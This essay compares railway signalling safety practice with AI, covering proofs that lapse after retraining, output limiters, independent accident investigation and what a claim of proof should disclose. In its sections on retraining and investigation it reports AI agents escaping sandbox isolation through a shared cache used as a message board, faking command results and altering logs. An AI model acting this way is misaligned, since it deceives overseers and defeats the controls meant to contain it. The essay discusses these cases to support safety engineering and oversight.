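One remedy is to use a conventional translator with fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. The other is to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which takes less work but catches only some of the errors. A requirement to do one or the other would not be hard to write, and this is probably the easiest of the six arrangements to set up.

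### What must engineers prove again after retraining?

Meteor's software ran unchanged for at least 18 years, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. RATP took about 18 months to approve SACEM. A developer that released a new model every six months would release three more in that time.

Retraining changes a network's parameters, so every proof about the old parameters lapses. Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and a required limit of 0.3 on the output. Suppose retraining changes one parameter from 1 to 1.6:

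```
Before   output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)            maximum 0.20
After    output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1.6 × ReLU(x2 − x1)      maximum 0.32
```

With x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6, the new network gives 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, which breaks the limit, but nothing in the old proof shows this.

The engineers have to calculate the bounds again, but if the network's task is the same, they can keep the property and the range of inputs, and they don't have to reconsider the limit of 0.3. Repeating the calculation is practical for small networks. If a tool spent its full 1,000 seconds on each of 1,000 photographs, it would need about 12 days on one computer or three hours on a hundred. The calculation is not yet feasible for large language models.

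The alternative is to prove something about the software that receives the network's answer:

```
proposed := network(x1, x2)
IF proposed ≤ 0.3 THEN output := proposed
ELSE output := 0.3
```

In the first case the output is at most 0.3 because the program has just checked that it is. In the second it is exactly 0.3. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about the network, so it still holds if the network is retrained.

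Even this short program has a trap. A network's arithmetic can go wrong and produce a special value called "not a number", and computers treat every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with it as false. The program above then takes the second branch and gives 0.3, which is within the limit. Suppose a programmer had written the test the other way round:

```
IF proposed > 0.3 THEN output := 0.3
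ELSE output := proposed
```

The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so a proof about ordinary numbers would hold for both. But the second version lets "not a number" through. The proof still holds after the network is replaced only if its model includes everything a network can produce, including no answer.

Different changes therefore call for different work:

| Change | Proof about the network | Proof about the limiter |
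|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the network | Repeat it | Still holds |
| Inputs now go beyond the proved range | Repeat it for the new range | Still holds |
| Engineers lower the limit to 0.25 | Compare the proved maximum with the new limit | Repeat it |
| Engineers change the processor | Check that it rounds in the same way | Check that it handles special values in the same way |
| The network gets a second output that avoids the limiter | Covers only the first output | Still true, but no longer protects anything |

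The last row may matter most for AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were running in separate sandboxes, enclosed environments that should have kept them apart. But they exchanged messages through an internal cache that one agent had turned into a message board. A proof that each sandbox was sealed could have been correct and still have missed this if its model of the system left out the cache.

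Retraining also affects how useful the system is. A new network might exceed the limit ten times as often, so that the limiter keeps overriding it. The proof would still hold, but the operator would have to test performance again. Developers are unlikely to update AI products as slowly as railways update signalling, and a proof of this second kind doesn't require them to.

### Who investigates when an AI system fails?

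The Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 allows inspectors from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) to enter railway property, seize equipment and records, and require people to answer questions. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

No AI investigator has powers like these. The closest equivalent so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried it out with Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them.

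| | RAIB on the Cambrian line | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | An Act of Parliament | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Who decided the scope | RAIB | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| If the company refuses | It may commit an offence | There is no investigation |
| Publication | RAIB publishes its own findings | The investigators publish, after OpenAI's redactions |
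| Main evidence | Laboratory tests, because staff had deleted the database | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning |

OpenAI could redact non-public information, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains. In an opening statement reprinted by beSpacific (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

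The limits on the investigation's scope mattered more. It focused on 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned corrections. Under similar limits, RAIB could have explained why a thread stopped on the Cambrian line, but not why the supplier, the client and the assessor had all missed the risk.

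On the other hand, OpenAI supplied the kind of evidence that RAIB lacked. RAIB had a legal right to seize records, but somebody had deleted the ones it needed.

Unlike rail investigators, AI investigators also face the risk that the systems they are investigating will tamper with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that an agent had deliberately faked, mostly in easily noticed tests. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators saw no sign that they had altered the source of the transcripts. There was so much text that the investigators used OpenAI's own models to help read it, including one responsible for about 5% of the agents' activity. They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

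Formal proof could help by showing that no agent can change or delete a log entry once the system has written it. This is a property of ordinary software, and engineers can specify it precisely. With such a proof, investigators could rely on the log even if they did not trust the agents.

Several people have asked for more than voluntary access. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise, and call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI, among other things, whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. The FRONTIER Act would make developers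 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its summary does not mention investigators with RAIB's powers.

Proofs about AI would need an independent body to investigate failures. When a proved system fails, the most likely cause is a false assumption, and the company that made the assumption is poorly suited to look for it. Governments could create such a body quickly by copying the ones in rail and aviation.

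### Would cheap proofs create demand?

Kleppmann expected the falling cost of proofs to create demand for them. If AI writes more code than people can read, a checked proof may be the only practical reason to trust it.

RATP had to stop requiring the B method because too few suppliers used it. If any competent supplier could get an AI system to write its proofs, a buyer could require proofs without excluding competent suppliers.

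Courts might push in the same direction. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Tugs did not generally carry radios at the time, but radios were cheap and would have prevented the loss. If a duty of care for AI companies became law, a similar argument could apply to a company that skipped a cheap proof, though no court has yet considered this.

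The opposing worry is that buyers will accept the word "proved" without asking what somebody proved. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language:

```
Claim        If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
Correct      3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x = 9 × 5 = 45
Translation  For every natural number x: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The translation is true even though the claim is false. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3 to the power x is never 5 when x is a natural number. The "if" part is therefore never true, which makes the whole statement true whatever follows "then". A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of the translation.

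A safety claim can go wrong in the same way. If the assumptions about a train contradict each other, a prover can derive both that it never collides and that it always does. Such mistakes are not rare. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The software accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that AI had written.

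When proofs take little work, it also takes little work to prove something trivial, and a seller who chooses the property will be tempted to pick an easy one. So the worry is justified wherever the seller writes the specification and nobody else reads it. It is much less justified where the buyer writes the properties, as RATP did when it examined finished software. Demand for proofs would improve safety if it came from such buyers, but would do little for safety if it came from companies that just wanted a certificate to show to customers.

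### What should a claim of proof disclose?

A reader can judge a claim of proof only with six pieces of information. The example in this table is an invented one, in which an AI system takes the place of the signaller at Pachl's junction and an interlocking program checks its requests:

| Item | What the supplier should disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The exact statement, a plain-language version, and who reviewed both | No two active routes conflict according to the control table |
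| Model | What the mathematics describes, and what it leaves out | The interlocking program, with an AI system that may send any request at any time; train movements are left out |
| Assumptions | Everything the proof takes for granted, and who checks each item in service | The table lists every conflict; the AI system has no other way to move the points |
| Tools | Every tool that could hide or introduce a fault, and the evidence for it | The translator from code to model, and the compiler |
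| Checker | The program that checked the proof, and any axioms or rules it accepted without proof | A separate checker that reads the solver's record; no added rules |
| Triggers | The changes that require a new proof or a new check | Any change to the program, table, track, compiler or connections, but not retraining of the AI system |

The supplier should also show that the assumptions can all be true together, by describing at least one realistic situation that satisfies them. That would have immediately exposed the flaw in the claim about powers of 3.

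Rules should state precisely what triggers a new review. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines partly as a change that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Officials would still have to write the criteria for recognising such a modification. A rule for proofs can be more precise, because a proof's model and assumptions list what it depends on. If anything on that list changes, somebody has to re-examine the proof.

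Trade secrets need not prevent this kind of disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact published reports to protect secrets, as long as they justified each redaction and gave the government the full text. A supplier could withhold a network's parameters from the public and let an assessor rerun the checker on the complete network. If the supplier withheld the property or the assumptions, however, outsiders would not know what had been proved.
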